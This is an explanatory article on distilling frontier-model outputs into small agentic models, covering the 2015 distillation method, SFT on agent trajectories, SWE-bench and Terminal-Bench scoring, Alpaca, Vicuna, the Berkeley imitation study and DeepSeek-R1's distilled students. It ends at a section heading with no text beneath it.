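# Distilling Frontier Model Outputs into Small Agentic Models

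## How a small model is trained on a larger one's outputs

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger and stronger, and the aim is a student that does much of what the teacher does at a fraction of the running cost. For language models, the outputs are text: answers to questions, the reasoning that leads to them and, more recently, long records of the teacher using tools to work through a task, such as repairing a program or setting up a server.

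A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts. Frontier models, the strongest public models at a given date, mostly stay on their owners' servers, and customers send them text through a programming interface, or API. A small model, with up to about 40 billion parameters, runs on one to a few GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Many small models are open-weight, so anyone can download the parameters, run them and train them further. This makes distillation affordable on a modest budget, because a developer can start from a model that somebody else has already paid to train on an enormous body of text and do only the final, much cheaper stage of training.

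### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Their problem at Google was that averaging the predictions of many neural networks gives better answers than any single network, but running all of them for every user takes too much computation. Rich Caruana and collaborators had already shown in 2006 that one small model could learn to imitate such an ensemble, and Hinton and colleagues generalised the method.

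Their central observation concerns wrong answers. An image classifier gives a picture of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, and a far tinier chance of being a carrot. Both are wrong, but the ratio between them carries information about which things the network treats as alike, and the bare label "car" leaves all of that out. To get at it, they adjusted the last layer of the network, the softmax, which turns raw scores zᵢ (logits) into probabilities pᵢ:

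pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is a temperature, normally 1. Suppose the teacher gives "car" a score of 10, "garbage truck" 4 and "carrot" 0. At T = 1 the probabilities come out at 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%, and a student learning from them would barely register the last two. At T = 5 they are 70%, 21% and 9%. The order stays the same, but the similarities are now large enough to learn from. Training then pushes the student's probabilities q, computed at the same temperature, towards the teacher's p by reducing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

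KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows when the student gives a low probability to something the teacher gives a high one. The 2015 paper uses the cross-entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ, which differs from the KL divergence only by a quantity that depends on the teacher alone, so both train the student identically. Where the correct labels were known, Hinton and colleagues added a second term, with a smaller weight, that rewards the student for predicting them. They also multiplied the KL term by T², because its gradients shrink in proportion to 1/T².

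Training a small network to match a large one's probabilities worked well on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors on the test images. The small one made 146 with ordinary training and 74 when matching was added. In another experiment, the small network's training images included no 3s, yet it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after a correction to one number that had biased it against that class. The correction was tuned on the test set, which inflates the figure somewhat, but the small network's ability to recognise 3s can only have come from the small probabilities the large network assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

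### Training on the teacher's text

A language model is also a classifier that, at each position, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, so the KL loss applies directly at each position. But the larger model's probabilities are hard to get. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, points out that commercial APIs do not expose the information the 2015 method needs, and that what people now call distillation is better described as training on synthetic data.

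In practice a developer sends the teacher a large number of prompts, keeps the text that comes back, and trains the student to predict that text token by token. This is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, and its loss is short:

L = −Σ log q(next token | everything before it)

A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the student gave it a probability of 1%.

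The two losses are closely related. If the teacher samples text from its own distribution p, the average of −log q over many samples approaches the cross-entropy between p and q, which is the loss Hinton and colleagues minimised, with T = 1. They differ in how much the student learns from each example. With probabilities, the student sees how the teacher rated every possible token at each position, whereas sampled text shows it only the token that was drawn, so it needs many more examples to recover the rest.

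### Agents and their trajectories

An agent is a language model that uses tools in repeated steps, reading the result of each step before taking the next. The model only writes text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input, supplies the tools and runs the commands. Performance can depend heavily on the harness. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of programming tasks in an early harness and 28.3% in a better one. A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, including the model's reasoning, its actions and the tool results.

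SFT on trajectories needs one change to the loss. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, give the general form, which without its optional weights is, for a single trajectory:

L = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

Here π is the student's probability, aₜ is what the teacher wrote at step t (its reasoning and its action), and hₜ is the history up to that point (the task, the earlier steps and every tool result). Tool results are therefore part of the student's input, but it isn't trained to predict them. A loss mask does this by setting those tokens' contribution to the loss to zero.

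In an invented example, a shop's software should give a discount on orders of 100 euros or more, but an order of exactly 100 euros gets none. The teacher fixes the bug in four steps.

| Step | Teacher's reasoning and action: in the loss | Tool result: context only |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read file | "The threshold is probably in pricing.py." Open pricing.py | Contents of the file, including `if total > 100` |
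| 2. Edit | "This comparison leaves out 100 itself." Change `>` to `>=` | Confirmation of the edit |
| 3. Run tests | "Check that nothing else broke." Run the test suite | 24 tests passed |
| 4. Submit | "The fix works." Submit the patch | None; the attempt ends |

The bug report at the start is only context, like the right-hand column. If the file is 3,000 tokens long and the teacher wrote 200 tokens, the loss counts only those 200. When the student later works on a real bug, the file system and the test runner will supply the other 3,000, so training the student to produce them would teach it to guess the contents of a file it has not opened.

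The SFT formula has no term for success, so training makes whatever the teacher did more likely, including its mistakes, unless someone filters them out first. In reinforcement learning (RL), the student makes its own attempts, a reward such as passing the tests scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. This takes a lot of computing because the student has to generate all those attempts. Interconnects reports that generation takes up most of the computing in RL and that another model's text cannot replace the student's own attempts.

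RL addresses a weakness that Luo and colleagues describe in SFT on trajectories. In SFT, the student trains only on histories that the teacher produced. When it makes an early mistake in deployment that the teacher would not have made, it reaches a situation its training data never covered and makes further mistakes. On-policy distillation, in which the student makes the attempts and the teacher scores or corrects them, also addresses this weakness.

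### Three grades of access

Which of these methods a developer can use depends on how much of the teacher is open to inspection.

A developer with access to the teacher's weights or probabilities can use every method described so far. The KL loss in its original direction penalises the student for giving low probability to outputs that are likely under the teacher. The reverse form, KL(q ‖ p), penalises the student for producing outputs that are unlikely under the teacher, which can suit a student too small to cover the teacher's whole range. The teacher can also score the student's own text token by token. However, two models often split text into different tokens, and their probabilities then can't be compared directly without further work. Anyone can get this level of access to open-weight models, and a company always has it to its own models.

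If the developer has the teacher's full text, including its reasoning, but not its token probabilities, they can't compute the KL loss. They can still run SFT on complete trajectories, which trains the student on the reasoning as well as the commands. The teacher can also correct the student's attempts or pick the better of two, and the developer can train on those judgements.

**Final text, or final text with a summary of the reasoning.** Closed providers increasingly return only this much and hide the raw reasoning traces. SFT on the answers still works, as does RL with the teacher's grades as the reward. Hiding an agent's reasoning still leaves its actions visible, because a customer who runs the harness must receive the commands to execute them. In the bug fix above, the quoted thoughts would be removed or summarized, but the edit and the test run would remain visible. The student would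 lose the explanation of why the teacher opened that file and changed that line, and would have to get the reasoning from another source or develop its own.

### How the results are scored

SWE-bench Verified, one of two benchmarks that recur in claims about distilled agents, consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and it has to change the code without seeing the tests. A task counts as resolved only if the changed code passes all the tests that a correct fix should make pass and all the tests that should still pass from before. A patch that breaks nothing but only partly delivers the wanted behaviour earns no credit, though *SWE-bench* (2023), the original paper by Carlos Jimenez and colleagues, has a category for such patches. The score is the percentage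 of tasks resolved.

"Verified" means that professional developers screened the tasks. OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 tasks from the original set, with three developers per task, and removed 68% of the tasks based on their objections. The 500 tasks in the verified set tend to be easy. A developer who knows the code should be able to complete 196 of them in under 15 minutes each, and only 45 should take more than an hour.

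Even so, OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and finds material faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce some of the official fixes from memory. Epoch AI, an independent research group, calls the benchmark's error rate relatively low. The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI audited the tasks most likely to be faulty. It found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole set. That is a serious problem for ranking models that score around 80%, but a much smaller one for distinguishing a model that scores 20% from one that scores 50%. Memorised fixes are a more serious concern for distillation, because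 a teacher that has memorised a solution may reproduce it in the trajectories its student learns from.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 covers more kinds of work. Its 89 tasks include compiling software, training models, configuring systems and solving security problems. Merrill and Shaw (2025) released it in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* as a harder and better-checked version of an earlier set. Each task comes with a written instruction, a container (an isolated software environment in which the agent works), a set of tests and a reference solution. According to Inspect Evals' *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the agent gets one attempt at each task per run and passes the task only if every test succeeds. The reported score is the average pass rate over repeated runs of the whole set, usually three, or five for the public leaderboard.

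Each of the 89 tasks is worth 1.1 percentage points, so gaps of two or three points mean little. The harness also matters. Inspect Evals measured Claude Haiku 4.5 at 37.1% in its own harness, compared with 28.3% on the leaderboard with Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference harness. A more lenient scorer and possible updates to the model may explain part of the difference.

Scores also need to be read with the benchmark's version number, since 30% can be weak on one version of Terminal-Bench and excellent on another. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* describes repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks, and by October 2026 the best score on the repaired version had reached 87.6%, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026). Version 3.0 is a new and much harder set, and Terminal-Bench reports a best score of 34.4% on its first release.

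### A worked case

*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes how an NVIDIA team trained three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on the outputs of DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model with 685 billion. The teacher worked in Terminus 2, which gives the model only a terminal. At each step the model reads the screen and replies with an analysis, a plan, the keystrokes to send and a note of whether the task is finished. The prompts came from existing collections of math and programming problems and from new terminal tasks that the teacher also wrote. The team removed any prompt that shared a run of 14 words or tokens with a Terminal-Bench task, and was left with roughly 490,000 training examples. Although the teacher's weights were available, the team used plain SFT on the teacher's text.

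On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the student with 8 billion parameters rose from 2.5% to 13.0%, the one with 14 billion from 4.0% to 20.2%, and the one with 32 billion from 3.4% to 27.4%. The teacher scored 38.2%, so the largest student closed about 70% of the gap. Training that student took 128 GPUs, many more than running it requires.

When Pi and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model only on the new terminal tasks that the teacher had solved, it scored 5.1%, compared with 12.4% when they left the failures in. They suggest that failed attempts show the student what errors look like and how to recover from them, which is plausible. But the unfiltered set was also three times as large, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of including failures from the effect of having more data.

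### What is in dispute

Companies routinely distil their own large models into the smaller, cheaper ones they sell. Anthropic said so in February 2026, in the same post that accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. Interconnects, which quotes the post, also credits internal distillation for much of the period in which Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus. Nobody in the field objects to distillation itself, and the dispute is over distilling another company's models. Leading providers' API terms, which customers accept in order to use a model, forbid training competing models on its outputs.

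Two questions remain. Can developers without frontier compute use distillation to get near-frontier agent behaviour, meaning performance within a stated margin of the best public model on the same benchmark at the same date? And can providers prevent this through terms of use, technical defences or government help?

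## Alpaca, Vicuna and the Berkeley imitation study

In March 2023 two university groups seemed to show that anyone could copy a leading chatbot for a few hundred dollars. Both started from LLaMA, a new family of base models from Meta. These models had learned to continue text from about a trillion tokens, but they had not been trained to answer requests and often failed to follow them. Both groups trained LLaMA to follow requests using text from OpenAI's models.

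### Alpaca

Stanford announced Alpaca on 13 March 2023. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 instructions with answers, all of which came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Three months earlier, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had worked out how to make a language model write such examples with almost no human labour. They wrote 175 tasks by hand, each an instruction with one worked example, and put them in a pool. Then they repeated four steps:

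1. Show the model eight instructions from the pool, six by humans and two by the model itself, and ask for new ones.
2. Ask the model whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers.
3. Have the model write an example. Normally it writes an input and then the answer. For classification tasks it picks the answer first and writes an input to fit, because otherwise the inputs come out lopsided (for a task about spotting grammar errors, the model mostly wrote correct sentences).
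4. Discard broken examples and any instruction whose wording is too close to one already in the pool, and add the rest.

Wang and colleagues ran this on GPT-3 and then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the results, so teacher and student were the same model. One of the team checked 200 examples and found only 58% of the answers acceptable. When text-davinci-003 rewrote all the answers, a GPT-3 trained on the new version did 10% better in human ratings. This was already distillation in the ordinary sense, since the answers came from a different model.

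Taori and colleagues used text-davinci-003 from the start. They also simplified the procedure by dropping the classification step, keeping one example per instruction and, according to Stanford's notes on the code, asking for 20 instructions at a time. The data cost less than $500. Training took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100.

The five student authors compared Alpaca's answers to everyday requests, such as writing an email, with those of its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The close result surprised the team, who warned that the test was limited in scale and diversity. They also noticed that Alpaca made things up more often than its teacher did. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974.

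Alpaca's low cost drew at least as much attention as its quality. *Alpaca a strong open source instruction following model*, a LessWrong forum discussion, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who thought people had not realised "what a big deal it is" that Stanford had built the model so cheaply.

### Vicuna and the 90% figure

Vicuna followed on 30 March 2023, from a team at Berkeley and four other universities that published as LMSYS. The team trained it on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. The conversations contained real requests and often ran over several turns, and the team did not have to query ChatGPT to get them. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reports that training the 13-billion-parameter version took a day on eight GPUs and cost about $300, while training the 7-billion version cost $140.

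The title of Vicuna's announcement included the claim "90%* ChatGPT Quality", with the asterisk leading to a note where this was labeled a "fun and non-scientific evaluation". GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, helped write 80 questions in eight categories and judged the answers. For each question, it received two chatbots' answers in a single prompt and scored each out of 10. Vicuna's total was 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693.

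A percentage of this kind is easy to misread because the base model already scores well above zero. In its own comparison with Vicuna, plain LLaMA-13B collected 513 points, or 6.4 out of 10 per question. By the same arithmetic, it would have had about 74% of ChatGPT's quality before any imitation, though this figure is rough because the two totals come from different pairings.

In June 2023 much of the same team tested GPT-4's reliability as a judge in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). When GPT-4 compared pairs of very similar answers, it gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. When its verdict changed, it usually preferred whichever answer came first. In marking math, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. Showing it its own solution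 first cut that to 3 of 20. Newer judges still have biases, which vary between models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that some models prefer longer answers, while Claude leans towards shorter ones and GPT-4o is close to neutral.

Still, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of the cases where neither called a tie, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another, so it was a reasonable stand-in for human preference on average. But Vicuna's average results obscured large differences between subjects. In comparisons with other chatbots on humanities questions, Vicuna-13B won 47.5% of the time and GPT-3.5, the model family behind the original ChatGPT, won 53.8%. On math questions, Vicuna-13B won 18.0% of the time and GPT-3.5 won 63.8%.

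### The conditions on the two releases

Neither group offered its model for business use. Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research for three reasons: LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use, OpenAI's terms prohibited using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models, and the team had not built adequate safety measures. They soon took down the public demo, citing its cost and weak content filters. But they had already published the recipe and the 52,000 examples, so anyone could repeat the training for $100.

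LMSYS released Vicuna's weights for non-commercial use and made its demo subject to LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's terms for the data and ShareGPT's privacy practices. It did not plan to publish the conversations. Applying OpenAI's terms to the demo does not establish that they had legal force over text that users had posted themselves.

### The Berkeley study

By May 2023, many people in the industry believed that closed models would soon have no advantage over open ones. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They were well placed to do so because several of them had built Koala, a chatbot of the same kind, the month before.

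They trained students from GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion, using 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Their broad dataset combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public Discord servers. They computed the loss only on the chatbot's side of each conversation, as with Vicuna.

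About 70 crowdworkers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Three people rated each pair, and the majority decided. They judged around 70% of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. Ratings by GPT-4 showed the same trends but were slightly lower for the students.

Unlike the study's earlier results, its benchmark scores did not support what the Vicuna announcement seemed to show. The team used standard benchmarks with known answers: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects), Natural Questions (factual questions), and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The students trained on broad data did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. Adding more imitation data did not help. The revised paper, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues' *The False Promise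 of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), added GSM8K (grade-school math problems), with the same result.

Narrow imitation worked much better. The team had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions, and in the revised paper they also collected its summaries of 200,000 passages. The scores below measure accuracy on the questions and word overlap with reference summaries for the news articles.

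| Imitation data | Questions, 7B | Questions, 13B | News summaries, 7B | News summaries, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain LLaMA) | 17 | 20 | 22.1 | 27.3 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 | 28.7 | 30.7 |
| Targeted at the task | 22 | 27 | 29.2 | 33.6 |
| *ChatGPT itself* | *31* | *31* | *39.9* | *39.9* |

Training on 6,000 targeted examples closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and ChatGPT on factual questions. Training on broad conversations instead lowered LLaMA's score by 5 points.

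The changes in the questions columns probably reflect more than knowledge gained and lost. Six thousand invented questions can hardly have contained the answers to most of the test. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match, and the targeted examples had answers of a few words, so some of the gain may have come from learning to answer briefly with what LLaMA already knew. A student trained on chatty replies would lose points under the same rule. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the declines came from a mismatch between conversational training and the benchmarks' format.

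The summaries fit the study's thesis less well. The revised paper describes the gains from broad data as slight, but the smaller student gained 6.6 points from broad data and 7.1 from targeted data.

### Why the raters were misled

The students learned to imitate ChatGPT's style closely. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, plain LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, while the student with the most training data did so 81% of the time. This was nearly as consistent as ChatGPT itself, which used a list 83% of the time when it answered the same prompt again. GPT-4 rated 57% of LLaMA's answers as authoritative in tone, compared with 98% of both the student's and ChatGPT's. The student's answers also tended to be longer when ChatGPT's were longer.

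A student model can copy ChatGPT's style and still get the answer wrong. One example in the study uses a prompt about how the actor-critic machine-learning method improves on an older one, REINFORCE. ChatGPT explains, mostly correctly, that actor-critic adds a second network, the critic, which estimates how good a situation is and so makes training more stable. The student's answer has the same opening paragraph, the same sort of list and the same closing summary, but it wrongly describes REINFORCE as having a separate critic for each action, when REINFORCE has no critic.

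A reader who knows the subject spots this at once, but a crowdworker paid about $15 an hour to rate answers on every subject probably doesn't. Raters also couldn't find errors by running code, because the team had removed coding prompts from the human test, reasoning that crowdworkers could not reliably check them. That was sensible, but it also removed a kind of task on which the benchmarks showed no improvement, and the remaining prompts favoured fluent prose.

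### A better base model or more imitation

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should build better base models instead of collecting more of ChatGPT's output. Scores rose steadily with the size of the base model but barely changed as they added imitation data. Their explanation is that a model acquires nearly all of its knowledge in pretraining, and fine-tuning mostly teaches it to use that knowledge. This is plausible because 150 million tokens of imitation data is only about 1/6,700 of LLaMA-13B's pretraining data.

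Imitation may even do harm when the teacher has learned facts that the student has not. Training LLaMA on a ChatGPT answer that contains such a fact rewards it for making specific claims about a subject it has learned nothing about. It will then do the same on other questions, where some of its claims will be false.

The findings implied that competitors would struggle to copy a company's lead in base models, but could much more easily copy a company that fine-tuned someone else's model on its own data.

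The evidence for the base-model conclusion is weaker than the confident wording suggests. It comes from only three models, and GPT-2 differs from LLaMA in more than size. The team also tried only SFT, and noted that RL using the teacher's judgements might work better.

Zheng and colleagues reported a partial counterexample a month later. Fine-tuning on ShareGPT conversations raised LLaMA-7B's MMLU score from 35.2 to 47.1, and LLaMA-13B's from 47.0 to 52.1. So broad imitation could improve capability, although GPT-3.5 was still far ahead at 70.0. Style and capability also responded differently to more data. With only 3,000 conversations, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 5.95 out of 10 in GPT-4's ratings and 37.3 on MMLU. With about 77 times as many tokens, its rating barely changed, to 6.00, while its MMLU score rose by almost ten points.

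Another response is to accept the findings but apply them only to attempts to copy everything ChatGPT does, not to attempts to copy a single ability. Many developers only want a model that summarises reports or answers one type of question, and the study's targeted experiments are encouraging for them. Gudibande and colleagues drew this distinction from the start, but in their 2023 abstract they called imitation "a false promise" without qualification. In the 2024 version, they acknowledge that it is useful for teaching models to follow instructions and avoid toxic output.

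Later work overturned the study's pessimism about problem solving, most visibly the 2025 distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which learned from a teacher's full reasoning traces. *RLKD* (2025) cites a 32-billion-parameter student that nearly matched OpenAI's o1-preview on math and coding benchmarks after training on only 17,000 traces. The study's emphasis on knowledge has held up better. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) found that copying reasoning patterns alone made a small model more accurate but did not widen the range of problems it could solve.

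## DeepSeek-R1's distilled models and the move from reasoning to tool use

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, along with six smaller models trained on such reasoning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a difficult American high-school mathematics contest, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, but anyone could read R1's and train on it. R1 has itself faced allegations of drawing on US models.

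*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, learned to reason through RL on problems whose answers a program could check. An early version, R1-Zero, earned rewards only for correct answers in the right format. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew far longer as it began to check its work and try other approaches.

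### 800,000 examples and six students

To make the training data, the team had a partly trained version of R1 answer each problem several times and kept only the correct answers. When no simple rule could check an answer, they used DeepSeek-V3 to compare it with a reference solution. They also discarded traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. That left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and the team added about 200,000 non-reasoning examples covering writing, factual questions, translation and some software engineering.

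The full set has 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all. That is almost 30 times the size of the largest imitation set in the Berkeley study. DeepSeek puts the cost of creating its set at $10,000 in GPU time, compared with $284,000 for the RL runs behind R1-Zero and R1. Neither figure includes the cost of training the base model.

The team then trained six Qwen and Llama models on this data for two or three passes, using only SFT. The table gives their scores as of January 2025, with two ordinary chatbots for comparison. MATH-500 is a set of easier contest problems, and LiveCodeBench consists of recent programming problems.

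| Model | Starting point | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B student | Qwen2.5-Math | 28.9% | 83.9% | 16.9% |
| 7B student | Qwen2.5-Math | 55.5% | 92.8% | 37.6% |
| 8B student | Llama 3.1 | 50.4% | 89.1% | 39.6% |
| 14B student | Qwen2.5 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 53.1% |
| 32B student | Qwen2.5 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 57.2% |
| 70B student | Llama 3.3 | 70.0% | 94.5% | 57.5% |
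| *R1* | DeepSeek-V3 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 65.9% |
| *GPT-4o (May 2024)* | | 9.3% | 74.6% | 32.9% |
| *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024)* | | 16.0% | 78.3% | 38.9% |

The 32-billion-parameter student came within seven points of o1 on AIME. The gains were uneven across subjects. The smallest student easily beat GPT-4o in mathematics but got only about half of GPT-4o's score in programming. The 70B student did no better than the 32B one, which suggests that size stopped helping at the top of the range, but the two came from different model families, so the comparison isn't clean.

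### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

In the R1 paper's experiments on Qwen2.5-32B, distillation from R1 worked better than applying RL, the method used to develop R1's reasoning, directly to the smaller model. After more than 10,000 steps of RL on math, programming and science problems, the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench. The distilled version scored 72.6% and 57.2%.

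RL also took more work than distillation. The model had to generate 512 attempts per step, over five million in total, whereas the distilled student was trained on about 800,000 finished examples for two or three passes.

So imitation was clearly the better first step for a developer who could get good traces. But the traces existed only because DeepSeek had already run RL on a model 20 times larger, and the comparison doesn't count the compute that took. It also covers only one base model and one RL recipe from early 2025, and a better recipe might have narrowed the gap.

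Developers can also combine distillation with RL. DeepSeek left RL out of its distilled models to isolate the effect of distillation, but said that adding it could improve them substantially. Other teams soon ran RL on DeepSeek's 7B student. Two of the resulting models averaged 52.9% and 51.6% over 12 benchmarks in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), compared with 42.9% for the original student.

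By 2026, RL contributed much more to model performance. Nathan Lambert (2026) argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation now mainly gives a model its first examples of a new kind of task, before a long process of filtering, further SFT and extensive RL. On this view, distillation contributes a shrinking share of the final performance.

### Why a trace carries more than an answer

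One of DeepSeek's training examples asks for the only positive integer n that makes a certain minimum, Sₙ, an integer too. The answer is 12. The trace pictures the sum as a path of n segments and uses calculus to find that Sₙ = √(n⁴ + 289). Calling this m, it rewrites the equation as

(m − n²)(m + n²) = 289

The only ways to factor 289 are 1 × 289 and 17 × 17. The second would make n zero, so the first must hold, which gives n = 12. The next step in the trace is a check that 12⁴ + 289 = 145².

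A student trained on the bare answer must learn to produce "12" directly from the question, and no general rule does that. With the trace, it learns many small steps, each following from the text before it. The loss covers thousands of tokens instead of one or two. The trace also gives the student an example of when to stop and check. Halfway through, a remark that the formula looks too simple leads to a second pass over the derivation.

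*The Distillation Game* (2026) compared training on answers alone with training on traces, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Training on questions and answers alone raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 0.8% to 3.4%. Training on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash raised it to between 52% and 55%. The starting score is so low that the model was probably failing to set out its work at all, and some of the gain must come from learning to do that. The advantage of traces was small on the harder MATH problems, where the model scored 12% to 16% with traces and 11% with answers alone.

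This partly revises the Berkeley study's distinction between style and ability. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that after a student is trained on long traces, the tokens whose ranking changes most are words such as "wait" and "but". Although these words look like style, "wait" often starts a check that can change a reasoning model's answer, whereas copying ChatGPT's lists and closing summaries did nothing for accuracy.

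### Choosing the questions and the teacher

DeepSeek published the weights of its distilled models but not the 800,000 examples used to train them, so other developers had to create their own training data. The most systematic attempt was OpenThoughts 3, which Guha and colleagues released in June 2025 after more than 1,000 experiments. In each experiment, they changed one step in how the data was made, produced 31,600 examples and trained the same 7B Qwen model on them.

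The choice of questions had a large effect on scores. Among 27 sources of programming questions, the best led to an average score 17 points above the worst. Using only the best two sources gave scores about 5 points higher than mixing 16. Keeping only the questions that a language model rated as hard, or answered at length, also helped.

Checking the answers mattered much less. Students trained on math answers verified by GPT models averaged 40.0%, compared with 41.6% for students trained on a random selection of the same size. This is surprising because DeepSeek had carefully kept only correct answers, but NVIDIA's team later saw something similar with failed terminal attempts. A long trace that ends in a wrong answer may still contain many good steps, and a strict filter probably removes the hardest questions first.

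QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, was a better teacher than R1, even though R1 scored 8 to 23 points higher on several of the benchmarks. For math questions, QwQ's students averaged 44.2% and R1's 41.6%. QwQ and the students belong to the same model family, which may have made its text easier for them to learn from. Lambert reports that open projects still have trouble using the strongest models as teachers, and that the best one is often "a smaller, surprising model". If so, cutting off access to the newest Claude or GPT would hinder distillation less than those models' lead on benchmarks suggests.

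More data helped throughout. The final dataset has 1.2 million examples but only about 75,000 questions, because the team collected 16 answers to each question. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) also found that more traces helped, contrary to earlier claims that about a thousand carefully chosen examples were enough.

The resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 53.3% on AIME 2025 and 51.7% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 38.0% and 34.5% for DeepSeek's 7B student. Its reported lead of 20.5 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is less certain because it is based on a score of 33.2% for DeepSeek's student. DeepSeek itself measured that score at 49.1%, which would reduce the lead to under five points.

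### Students too small for long traces

Long traces do not suit every student. Li and colleagues trained ten models on solutions to the same 7,500 math problems. One version of the data had long traces from an early QwQ, including checking and backtracking, and the other had concise solutions from an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. The table shows the Qwen students' average scores on five math benchmarks in February 2025.

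| Student | Long traces | Short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Llama models showed the same pattern, and the change again came between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues also report that small students learn better from small teachers, but they have less evidence for this. With a 72B teacher instead of a 3B one, the 0.5B student scored 3.5 points lower, the 1.5B student scored less than one point lower, and the 3B student scored slightly higher.

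They suspect that small models lack the background knowledge to follow a long argument, because the penalty was much smaller for a 1.5B model already specialised in mathematics. DeepSeek's 1.5B student may have done so well on long traces because it also started from a math model and saw about a hundred times as many examples. DeepSeek did not train a version on short solutions, so it is unclear whether that would have worked better.

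Training on a mix of one long trace for every four short solutions gave the 3B Qwen student an average score of 45.9, higher than training on either kind alone. Later work has mostly confirmed the problem and refined this remedy. *MI-Distillation* (2026) finds that long traces cause stronger updates to a student's parameters than short ones do, in a narrower set of directions. Its method blends an ordinary model with a reasoning model in different proportions to generate a range of intermediate traces, then picks those that are informative but still learnable for each student. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) notes that students of such blended teachers usually do best when the proportions are somewhere in the middle.

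### Why reasoning is not enough for an agent

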